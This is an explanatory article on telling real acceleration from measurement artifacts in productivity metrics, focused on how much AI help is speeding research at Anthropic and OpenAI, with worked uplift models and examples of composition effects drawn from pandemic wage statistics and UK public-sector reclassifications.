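# Detecting Real Acceleration in Noisy Measures of Organizational Productivity

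## What it means for research to accelerate

Organizations track their productivity through proxies such as orders shipped, patents filed, papers published, and lines of code written. Detecting acceleration in these figures means deciding, from a short and noisy record, whether the underlying work has sped up permanently. Economists face this problem with whole economies, and factory managers face it with single production lines. It is most pressing today at the handful of companies that build the most capable AI models and use those models to do their research.

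A company's output metric can double without its research going twice as fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The same essay calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Using that figure to work out how much research has sped up takes several steps, most of which rest on rough estimates.

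### Level, growth rate and acceleration

The level of a quantity is its value at a given date. Its growth rate is how fast the level changes, usually in percent per year, and acceleration is a lasting rise in the growth rate. A laboratory that goes from 100 papers a year to 200 and then stays at 200 has had a one-time gain. A laboratory whose annual paper count used to grow by 10 percent a year and now consistently grows by 20 percent has accelerated.

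Many quantities in AI grow by a multiple, and this makes plots in raw units treacherous. When something doubles every year, each year's increase is larger than all the earlier increases put together, so the curve always seems to have just taken off. Analysts get round this by plotting the logarithm. If a quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every d years, then

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/d

which is a straight line with slope 1/d. A constant rate of growth gives a straight line, and an acceleration gives an upward bend.

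Progress that seems to accelerate on a linear scale can seem to slow on a log scale. Anthropic's essay lists the length of the software tasks that three Claude models could complete, measured in human working time: about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. In minutes, the second year's gain was about seven times the first year's. But the length doubled about four and a half times in the first year and only three times in the second, so the line through these models gets flatter on a log chart. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic concludes from the wider record that the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. If so, a log chart of that record should bend upward, which readers can check.

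Even on a log scale, a one-time gain and a true acceleration look alike at first. Suppose a score, already in log units, has been rising by 2 points a quarter. After the fourth quarter, either a single improvement adds 3 points and the score then keeps rising by 2 a quarter (a level shift), or the pace doubles to 4 points a quarter (a slope change).

| Quarter | Old trend | Level shift | Slope change |
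|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 5 | 108 | 111 | 110 |
| 6 | 110 | 113 | 114 |
| 7 | 112 | 115 | 118 |
| 8 | 114 | 117 | 122 |

Over quarters 5 and 6, both histories average 112, 3 points above the old trend. An analyst whose readings are off by a point or two in either direction cannot tell them apart at that stage. But the forecast score for two years after quarter 8 is 133 in one case and 154 in the other.

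Real series can contain both a one-off jump and a steeper trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared AI models from before and after the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On three of four capability measures, the best fit had both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep as before.

How a speedup appears in a series also depends on whether the series tracks a flow or a stock. Research throughput, the amount of useful research finished per unit of time, is a flow. The capability of a company's models is closer to a stock, because it builds up from all the research so far. If throughput doubles and stays doubled, a chart of throughput shows a level shift, while a chart of capability shows a slope change, since every month now adds twice as much. A one-time jump in what researchers get done can therefore be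 a real acceleration in model capability. But Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a faster-moving field also uses up its easy ideas faster, so the help researchers get from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

### What can move a metric

When a productivity figure changes, the change has up to five parts:

**observed change = real change + changed measurement + changed composition + behavior aimed at the metric + noise**

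Effects that multiply in raw units add on a log scale, so a measured rise can be written as a sum of separate effects. Anthropic's eightfold rise is three doublings, and the task is to work out how many of them reflect faster research.

Some of the eightfold increase in code may come from how it is measured, since a line of code doesn't represent a fixed amount of work. In early 2025, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI help on programming tasks. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR reanalyzed the data and found that developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by his central value of 1.83, which is admittedly rough, reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and removes nearly one of the three doublings. The choice of baseline can also vary. Anthropic's essay compares the 2026 figure with 2021–2025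 in its introduction and with 2024 later on, although code per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025.

Composition means who or what goes into an average. Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. If salespeople start to write a little code, the average falls, and if occasional contributors stop, it rises, even if no engineer works differently. Kwa doubts that this explains much of the eightfold rise, but the effect can be large elsewhere. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows it in the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to speed up for this to happen. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth rate moved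 toward Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

When people benefit from raising a metric, it stops being a reliable measure, which economists call a Goodhart effect. Anthropic says that it does not reward staff for lines of code, which removes the obvious motive to inflate the count. Kwa also worries that researchers may write more code with AI than their research needs because it is fun. In that case, the amount of code would grow faster than research progress even though nobody was trying to inflate it.

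The remaining distortion is noise, such as a large migration that happens to land in one quarter or a slow month after a launch. Unlike the other distortions, noise averages out as data accumulate. Ten more quarters of data would not correct for a change in how a metric is defined.

Real acceleration can have several causes. Kwa estimates that computing power grows threefold a year, which would speed up research even if AI contributed nothing.

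### Four kinds of measure

Activity measures count work as it is done, such as lines of code merged, experiments launched, and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) consumed. They are easy to collect, available daily, and among the first measures to change, but they are also the least directly connected to what a company values.

Output measures count finished things, such as bugs fixed or training methods that reach the same score with less computing power, but these are hard to weigh. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and that the engineer in charge estimated a human would have needed four years. That was real output, but it is hard to count as four years of progress. Anthropic lists it among jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so the company had evidently not thought it worth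 four years of an engineer's time.

Another way to measure acceleration is to ask staff how much more they produce. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. People can allow for dead ends and wasted work that output counts miss, but they can also be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on similar grounds, adding that the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic expects the true figure for March to be somewhat below four.

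The last kind of measure is the capability of the finished product, scored on benchmarks or on an index that combines many of them. It is the closest to what decision makers care about, and busywork cannot inflate it. But new models come out only every few months, and their scores reflect everything that went into them, including computing power. Epoch AI also notes that more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and it corrects for this by interpolating between releases.

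*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for AI companies to track and argues that no single one is enough. Much of the value comes from comparing them. If the amount of code has risen eightfold and staff report a fourfold gain, but the models are still improving on their old trend, either the gain has not reached the models yet or much of it was not real.

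### Automation share, labor uplift and overall speedup

People measure how much AI is speeding up AI research in three ways. Automation share is the fraction of some kind of work that AI does. Labor uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than they would without it. Overall speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because of AI help, given limits such as computing power.

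Anthropic's automation share for code was above 80 percent in May 2026, meaning AI wrote more than four lines for every line a human wrote. This does not mean engineers were five times as fast, because some lines are much harder than others, people spend time instructing the AI and checking its work, and writing code is only part of research. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI cuts that half to nothing, the same work still takes half a week, so the uplift is two even though the automation share of coding is 100 percent. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already met it, with human code review as the new bottleneck. A low automation share doesn't rule out acceleration either, since research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it, as METR argued in its objection to the February risk report.

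Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines labor uplift as the X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI help and losing it but having staff who work X times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. This speedup is worth far more than X times as many employees, because a team of ten does not think ten times as fast as one person. Uplift also differs from how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI, since people with AI take on low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped.

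Kwa's analysis makes it possible to follow one number through the whole chain. Suppose that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and that code and other work combine in the standard economic form called Cobb-Douglas, in which each input has diminishing returns. An eightfold rise in code then gives a labor uplift of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

This exceeds the limit of two in the Amdahl example because researchers with cheap code use more of it. But they also need computing power for experiments. With Redwood Research's rough formula, in which research speed equals labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, and with compute held fixed, the speed of research rises by

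2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

Redwood Research estimates that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. Applying this estimate to Kwa's figure of 1.77 gives 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5. The eightfold increase in code therefore corresponds to about 50% faster AI progress, even though nobody miscounted or exaggerated.

The constants in this chain are guesses, and the conclusions are sensitive to them. Redwood Research estimates that a fourfold labor uplift would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, but the other exponents it considers plausible give anything from 1.3 to 2.1. Estimates of the uplift needed to double the overall pace vary even more. Kwa puts it at about 3.5-fold, Redwood Research at 5.3-fold, and Cotra at four- to ninefold, or perhaps tenfold once the easy ideas are gone. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026,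 it wrote that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which is about fortyfold on the survey's figure. Redwood Research finds that very hard to believe, and the other estimates are also far lower. A company whose staff really are four times as productive could therefore be close to doubling its pace of progress or far from it, depending on which estimate is right.

Confusing these quantities has consequences for policy. Anthropic had to reword its own safety threshold after readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling the growth of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. With Redwood Research's constants, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up capabilities progress by only about 30 percent. *Four views of AI automation* argues more broadly that gains do not automatically pass from the model to the researcher, or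 from the researcher to the company. A model may excel at tasks that were not the bottleneck, and a researcher who finishes work faster may then have to wait for computing resources.

### Why AI companies watch for it

AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time available for making it safe. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers and policy experts, describes two dangers. People would understand and control less of the research, and they would have less time to notice a problem and respond. If two years of capability gains arrive in one, safety researchers have half the calendar time. That might not matter if AI sped up their work equally, but Chan and colleagues argue that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure than capability. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*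 (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled within a year.

A company that misses an acceleration keeps reviews and safeguards designed for a slower pace of research. Toner and colleagues warn that outsiders might see little until the resulting systems were already in use. Missing an acceleration is a realistic risk. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic judged in August 2026 that it had not yet reached its threshold for a doubled pace, but it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe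 from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning line.

False alarms also do harm. A company that slows down because someone redefined a metric may lose its lead to less careful rivals, governments may rush into badly drawn restrictions, and fewer people will listen to the next warning. Waiting for more data makes a false alarm less likely, but it delays the response to a real acceleration. In the eight-quarter example, an analyst who holds out until quarter 8 waits a year, during which the accelerating company makes as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace.

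## Code, tokens and experiments as signs of research speed

Counts of code, tokens and experiments can change before a new model is ready to test, whereas METR (2026) calls capability trends "intrinsically a lagging metric". OpenAI and Anthropic each published several of these activity counts during 2026, and nearly all rose steeply. Each company chose what to release, and Toner and colleagues warn that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on such voluntary disclosures.

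Analysts have made the most progress with counts of merged code, which a model converts into research speed. Counts of tokens and experiments are harder to convert, but they help show where AI is saving time.

### Agent time and spending

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 hours of agent runtime per eight-hour human day. That total includes agents working in parallel and the subagents they launch.

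Agent runtime is an input to research. An hour spent on a dead end adds as much to total runtime as an hour spent fixing a serious bug. If a faster model did the same work in half the time, total runtime would fall.

OpenAI also measured its researchers' use of agents in dollars, at the prices outside customers pay. The median researcher used agents modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of computing a day. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. These amounts would change if OpenAI changed its prices, even if nobody worked differently.

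The two figures differ nearly twelvefold, so a minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of the 3.1 workdays. An organization's total can triple because a tenth of its staff start running dozens of agents overnight, while everyone else works much as before. OpenAI also uses "researcher" broadly, to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

### Experiments, task success and requests for help

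The number of experiments is closer to what a research organization is trying to produce. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, even though the company had temporarily shut down a training service in late July. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew substantially over the period, and more computing power would let the same people run more experiments without help from AI. A ten-minute trial and a week-long training run also each count as one experiment, so the total rises when researchers split their work into smaller tests.

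OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose across these groups, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group still needed at least one human intervention. On a similar measure at Anthropic, with Claude as the judge, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

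Both rates depend on what people choose to delegate. The rates fall when staff come to trust an agent and give it harder problems, and rise when staff learn its weaknesses and stop giving it problems it cannot solve. Sorting tasks by difficulty removes only part of this effect.

Giving every model the same task allows a sound comparison between them. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic cautions that the 52-fold figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left and does not carry over to real training runs.

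OpenAI's most persuasive chart may be the one showing a decline in daily posts to one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Nobody had a reason to push this number down for show, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments also saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. More reliable infrastructure could also have caused these declines.

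When researchers ask their colleagues fewer questions, they also spend less time waiting, which counts of code and runtime don't measure. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that AI can speed up research long before it can run a whole project, by shortening the time between an idea and its result. Suppose a training run crashes at seven in the evening. If an agent notices and restarts it, the researcher has a result in the morning instead of the following night. The project gains most of a day, although the researcher works about the same hours.

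OpenAI's breakdown of agent use fits this account. In January agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August all kinds of use had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its activity metrics because the tasks agents cannot do will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

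### How much of the work AI leads

The share of work that is automated can be measured across all research, not just coding. On September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive called for an industry slowdown, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a graph of its research and development work by level of automation.

The graph uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, with levels in between at which AI assists, collaborates or leads. AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It also reports that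 more than 90 percent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and that none was fully autonomous.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. The method is systematic, but the investigator and the grader are both versions of the system whose role they assess. If Claude tends to overrate what AI contributes, the grader may well repeat the investigator's mistake.

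Steady change could produce the index's apparent sharp acceleration from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, because a task counts only once it crosses the line between "collaborates" and "leads". Suppose AI involvement across tasks follows a bell curve, and the whole curve moves at a constant speed toward more AI. If 0.8 percent of tasks are past the line in February and 26 percent in August, the same movement would put 87 percent past it by the next February. The share would rise by 25 points in the first half-year and 61 in the second. Later gains would shrink because few tasks would be left to cross.

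### From more code to faster research

Anthropic's code count has a useful baseline, because lines merged per engineer per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. By Kwa's reading of the company's chart, the count was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Programmers elsewhere were also producing far more code. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is about 14 billion a year, but few people would conclude that the world's software is now improving fourteen times as fast.

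Amdahl's law gives a first estimate of the gain. Let β be the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI, and g the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If every project needs a fixed amount of code, the time for a project falls from 1 to (1 − β) + β/g, and the uplift is

U = 1 / [(1 − β) + β/g]

With β = 0.5 and g = 8, U is about 1.8, already close to its limit of 2.

But researchers do not keep the amount of code fixed. A team that used to argue over which of five ideas to build can now build all five and compare them. Kwa's Cobb-Douglas estimate allows for this. It comes from a production function, which gives output as a function of the inputs:

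Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Here Y is research output, C is code and N is everything else a researcher produces, such as ideas, analysis and writing. If AI multiplies C by M and leaves N unchanged, then N cancels out of the ratio of new output to old, and

U = M^β

Kwa's uplift figure of 2.83 assumes β = 0.5, about the median of what people tell him is reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. This choice has a large effect, since the uplift would be 1.9 if coding took 30 percent of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70 percent.

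Cobb-Douglas also fixes how easily code can stand in for other work, and nobody knows how easily it can in AI research. A more general form, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), leaves this open:

Y = [β C^ρ + (1 − β) N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs with σ = 0 are useless without each other, like left and right shoes, while inputs with a high σ are nearly interchangeable, like butter and margarine. The Cobb-Douglas function has σ = 1.

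If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, two equations follow:

U = [β g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Anthropic published M but not g. For any assumed σ, however, the two equations can be solved for g and U. Kwa's results for M = 8 and β = 0.5 include these:

| Elasticity σ | Speedup per hour of coding, g | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift, U |
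|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers gain little from having more of it and shift their time elsewhere. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free nearly all the time it used to take. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the week on it, so a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise, but that speedup applies to most of their work.

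The offset is nearly exact at M = 8 by coincidence. Close to σ = 1, raising σ by a small amount Δσ changes the logarithm of U by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × Δσ

The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. At M = 8 it is only 0.08. The uplift stays within 3 percent of 2.83 for all σ from 0.5 to 2.

If the code count keeps climbing, analysts will no longer be able to estimate the uplift well without knowing σ. At M = 20, the same equations give an uplift of 3.4 for σ = 0.5 and 6.0 for σ = 2. The most direct evidence on σ is how researchers spend their time. σ is below 1 if the share of time they spend coding has fallen since AI arrived, and above 1 if it has grown. Anthropic could measure this share fairly easily.

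If σ were 0.3, Anthropic's contributors would spend only 3.5 percent of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible. If σ were 0, total code could never have more than doubled. He concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, so other work is not a strict bottleneck.

Kwa prefers counting code to measuring coding speed for the same reason. If a company knew only that an hour of coding had become eight times as productive, the uplift could be anything from 2.2 (at σ = 0.5) to 4.5 (at σ = 2). The amount of code people produce narrows this range because it also reflects how useful they find more code. That inference fails if people write code for reasons other than its usefulness.

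### How much of the new code counts

M should measure useful research code, but Anthropic counted lines of code. Kwa's correction for verbosity (extra lines that do the same job) lowers M from 8 to about 4.4, though it is based on only ten developers, who used models that are now long out of date. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, the correction lowers labor uplift from 2.83 to about 2.1. A 45 percent cut in useful code reduces the uplift by only about a quarter because the formula gives each extra line less value than the one before.

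The timing of the rise suggests that verbosity does not explain most of it. AI was already writing the majority of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and Kwa has the impression that later models are not much wordier. If so, most of the climb from 2.5 to 8 came from real code. But he raises a serious concern that verbosity may rise along with speed, because nobody trims code that arrives faster than people can read it.

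AI also does not speed up all code equally. An error in a chart for a meeting may do little harm, but a mistake in the software that runs a large training job is expensive, so people check that software more carefully. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that AI speeds up high-stakes work by only the cube root of the factor for low-stakes work. If low-stakes code took half of coding time before AI, an eightfold total implies that AI made low-stakes code about 23 times as fast to write and high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. Labor uplift is then 2.49, and it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits that Kwa finds plausible. Correcting for verbosity as well lowers that range to 1.84 to 2.08.

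Some of the new code does something new that was not much needed for research. Kwa's colleagues at METR now generate tools that they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or a complete rewrite of a statistical method for one check. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, including optional tools such as interactive dashboards.

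This work has some value, and the production function already allows for diminishing returns. Kwa also proposes a floor on its value, though a very low one. If AI makes a task less than 25 times as fast, and a sensible researcher still thinks it worth doing, an hour of that task by hand must have been worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of ordinary coding. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose, and half of what remains after adjusting for that is close to worthless, M falls from 8 to 2.7 and labor uplift falls to about 1.6. Neither correction is extreme. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

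His floor also depends on researchers using their time sensibly, as does the argument about substitutability. In the model, an eightfold rise in code counts as proof that researchers find more code worth having, and so that other work is not a strict bottleneck. If they write some of it for fun, or because managers encourage them to use AI, the bottleneck may be tighter than the model implies. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets faster, whereas verbosity should stay closer to a constant factor.

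The denominator, the number of active contributors, is less of a concern. For it to explain even one of the three doublings, the count would have had to fall by half while the amount of code stayed the same.

The use of an average matters more. Anthropic describes the "typical engineer", but Kwa treats the figure as a mean, which a few prolific people can raise a lot. Suppose a tenth of the staff produce 44 times as much code as before and the rest produce 4 times as much. The mean is still 8. But with β = 0.5, the uplift is 6.6 for the heavy users and 2 for the others, so the average uplift is 2.5 instead of 2.83. OpenAI's spending figures suggest that users can realistically differ this much. The mean also includes engineers who build products. If AI helped them more than it helped researchers, the figure overstates the gain in research.

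Correcting other omissions would raise the estimate. All these calculations assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made other research work 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa estimates the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, writing after the release of Mythos Preview that April, guessed with low confidence that the uplift from all AI help was about 1.55. The code count alone cannot show which figure is closer, because plausible corrections for verbosity and low-value code are large enough to account for the difference.

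### From labor uplift to overall speedup

Faster researchers still have to share the same computers, so the next step is Greenblatt's formula for research speed, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research. Doubling labor alone raises it by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double research speed with no extra compute, labor uplift has to reach

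2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5

This is Kwa's figure for a doubling. Greenblatt's figure is 5.3 because it also includes the third of AI progress that comes from larger training runs. Research therefore has to run 2.5 times as fast to double the pace of capability progress.

The exponents are a matter of judgment. Redwood Research considers a labor exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 "somewhat plausible" too, and the answers spread widely over that range:

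| Labor exponent | Research speed at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double research speed | Uplift needed to double capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The disagreement over labor uplift matters less. With the central exponent, Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 implies that capabilities improve about 18 percent faster than they would without AI, and Kwa's 2.5 implies about 44 percent. Neither is close to a doubling. With a labor exponent of 0.7, Kwa's figure would give about 60 percent.

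These results describe the effect of AI help alone, but compute has also grown. At Kwa's estimate of threefold growth a year, compute multiplies research speed by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, in one year. That is nearly as much as the factor of 1.8 the formula gives for the whole eightfold rise in code.

The form of the equation is also uncertain. Greenblatt leans toward Cobb-Douglas for changes of less than about thirtyfold, but accepts that labor and compute may be harder to substitute for each other than Cobb-Douglas assumes. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is 0.5, with the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45, research speed is 1/(0.55/labor + 0.45). Doubling research speed then takes an elevenfold labor uplift, compared with 3.5-fold under Cobb-Douglas. However fast the researchers become, research on the same computers can never run more than about 2.2 times as fast, which is less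 than the 2.5 times needed to double the pace of capability progress.

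## Reorganizations, changed definitions and other false breaks

All these conversions start from a ratio between two counts, and the ratio means little unless both counts cover the same people, code and tools. AI companies hire quickly, move teams around and replace their tools every few months, so coverage often changes, and the resulting jumps in the ratio can look exactly like faster research.

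### Averages that rise when nobody changes

A reorganization can raise a division's average share of AI-written code even when nobody works differently. Suppose a research division has 100 people who all produce the same amount of code. AI writes 80 percent of the code for 60 of them and 20 percent for the other 40, so the division's average is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 percent. The company then moves 30 of the 40 lighter users to another division. The 60 heavy users now make up six-sevenths of those who remain, and the average rises by 15 points to 71 percent.

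The other division's average can rise as well. If it had 100 equally productive people with an AI share of 10 percent, the thirty newcomers raise that share to about 12 percent. Both divisions can report progress even though the average across the two stays at 33 percent.

A standard formula separates the two kinds of change. Let sᵢ be group i's share of all the code and xᵢ the percentage of that group's code that AI writes. The average is the sum of sᵢxᵢ, and its change from one period to the next is

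ΔA = Σ s̄ᵢ Δxᵢ + Σ x̄ᵢ Δsᵢ

where a bar means the midpoint of the before and after values. The first sum is the within-group part, which comes from people changing how they work. The second is the between-group part, or composition effect. In the example no group's percentage changed, so the first sum is zero. The heavy users' share of the code rose by 0.257 and the light users' share fell by the same amount, so the second sum is 0.257 × 80 − 0.257 × 20 = 15.4 points, which is the whole rise.

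The formula is more useful when people's habits change during the reorganization. If the heavy users also went from 80 to 84 percent in that quarter, and the light users from 20 to 30, the average would reach 76.3 percent, up 20.3 points. The within-group part is then 0.729 × 4 + 0.271 × 10 = 5.6 points, a little over a quarter of the total. These weights are midpoints between the old and new shares, which is only a convention. The old shares would give 6.4 points and the new ones 4.9.

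The between-group part is not always an artifact. If the sixty heavy users doubled their output and nobody moved, the average AI share would rise from 56 to 65 percent even if each person's share stayed the same. The formula counts this rise as composition, but the extra output may be real.

### American wages in the spring of 2020

The same arithmetic distorted a national statistic during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the US economy lost 21 million jobs, yet average hourly earnings were about 8 percent higher than a year before, the fastest growth since the series began in 2006. *The Pandemic's Effect on Measured Wage Growth* (Rouse and Gimbel, 2021) explains that the average rose because millions of low-paid workers had lost their jobs and dropped out of it while better-paid staff worked from home, not because employers had given large raises.

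Erin Crust, Mary Daly and Bart Hobijn of the San Francisco Fed (2020) checked this by following the same people over time. The published median of full-time weekly earnings grew by 10.4 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2020. Among people who had held full-time jobs throughout, growth was almost 8 percentage points lower. Since the end of 2019, wage growth had sped up by 6.4 points in the published series but slowed by 2.4 points for people who stayed in full-time jobs.

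An analyst without individual records can hold the mix of groups fixed instead. *Compositional Distortions to a Measure of Wage Growth during the Pandemic* (Higgins, 2021) did this with 253 industry groups, nearly all divided further by type of worker. The adjustment reduced the measured increase in hourly earnings from March to April 2020 from 4.6 percent to 1.1 percent. Higgins suspects that even the remaining 1.1 percent reflects changes in who was working, because the groups were still too coarse. An AI company that separates only "research" from "product" would miss a shift from junior to senior staff within research.

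Composition effects also distort later comparisons. The average wage was $30.07 in April 2020 and $29.96 in March 2021, so Rouse and Gimbel warned that annual wage growth might turn negative just as the economy recovered. Similarly, the reorganized division's year-on-year growth would look strong for twelve months and then drop, which a reader could mistake for a slowdown.

Slow changes in composition are harder to spot than sudden ones. Howard, Rich and Tracy, in *Pandemic pushed the U.S. into recession … and hourly wages rose?*, attribute 5.3 points of a 7-point acceleration in one wage measure to composition. But in the two decades before the pandemic, composition usually lowered wage growth, by 0.77 points on average, because newcomers start on low pay and retirees leave on high pay. In a growing company, new staff similarly hold down output per head while they learn the job. If the company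 stops hiring, output per head climbs for some months as the last newcomers catch up, which looks like a change in slope on a chart. Tracking a fixed group of people doesn't solve the problem, because they all gain experience, whereas the average experience of the whole staff may stay the same.

Departures can also raise an average. In February 2026 The Irish Times reported that senior staff were leaving OpenAI (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*). If the people who leave a laboratory mostly set direction and write little code, code per head rises even though the laboratory has lost some of its research judgment.

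### Reclassified teams

Sometimes people stay in the same job and only their category changes. In the second quarter of 2012, British statisticians moved the staff of England's further education and sixth form colleges from the public to the private sector. ONS's *Public Sector Employment, UK* (2014) counts about 176,000 staff in further education colleges and 20,000 in sixth form colleges. OBR's *General government employment* therefore gives the official projected fall in government jobs as 1.1 million, or 929,000 without the reclassification. A UK government table shows public employment without the colleges back to 1999. Ten years after the change, statisticians decided to move the colleges back to the public sector, as the UK government's *Further education reclassification* (2022) explains, so anyone with a long series had to adjust it again in the other direction.

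Reclassification can produce a gradual trend instead of a visible jump. Whenever an English school run by a local authority became an academy, its staff were reclassified from local to central government. ONS counted 15,000 staff reclassified this way in the third quarter of 2014 and 53,000 over the year. Similarly, if an AI company transferred engineers into its research division one team at a time, the division's code output would rise steadily.

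### Changed definitions, coverage and denominators

AI writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges, but the company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more. Both figures can be right because, as Anthropic explains, the lower one counts only lines merged to production that its records can attribute to Claude, while the higher one includes scripts and experimental code. A chart that switched from the first definition to the second would rise by about ten percentage points, and the human share would seem to halve.

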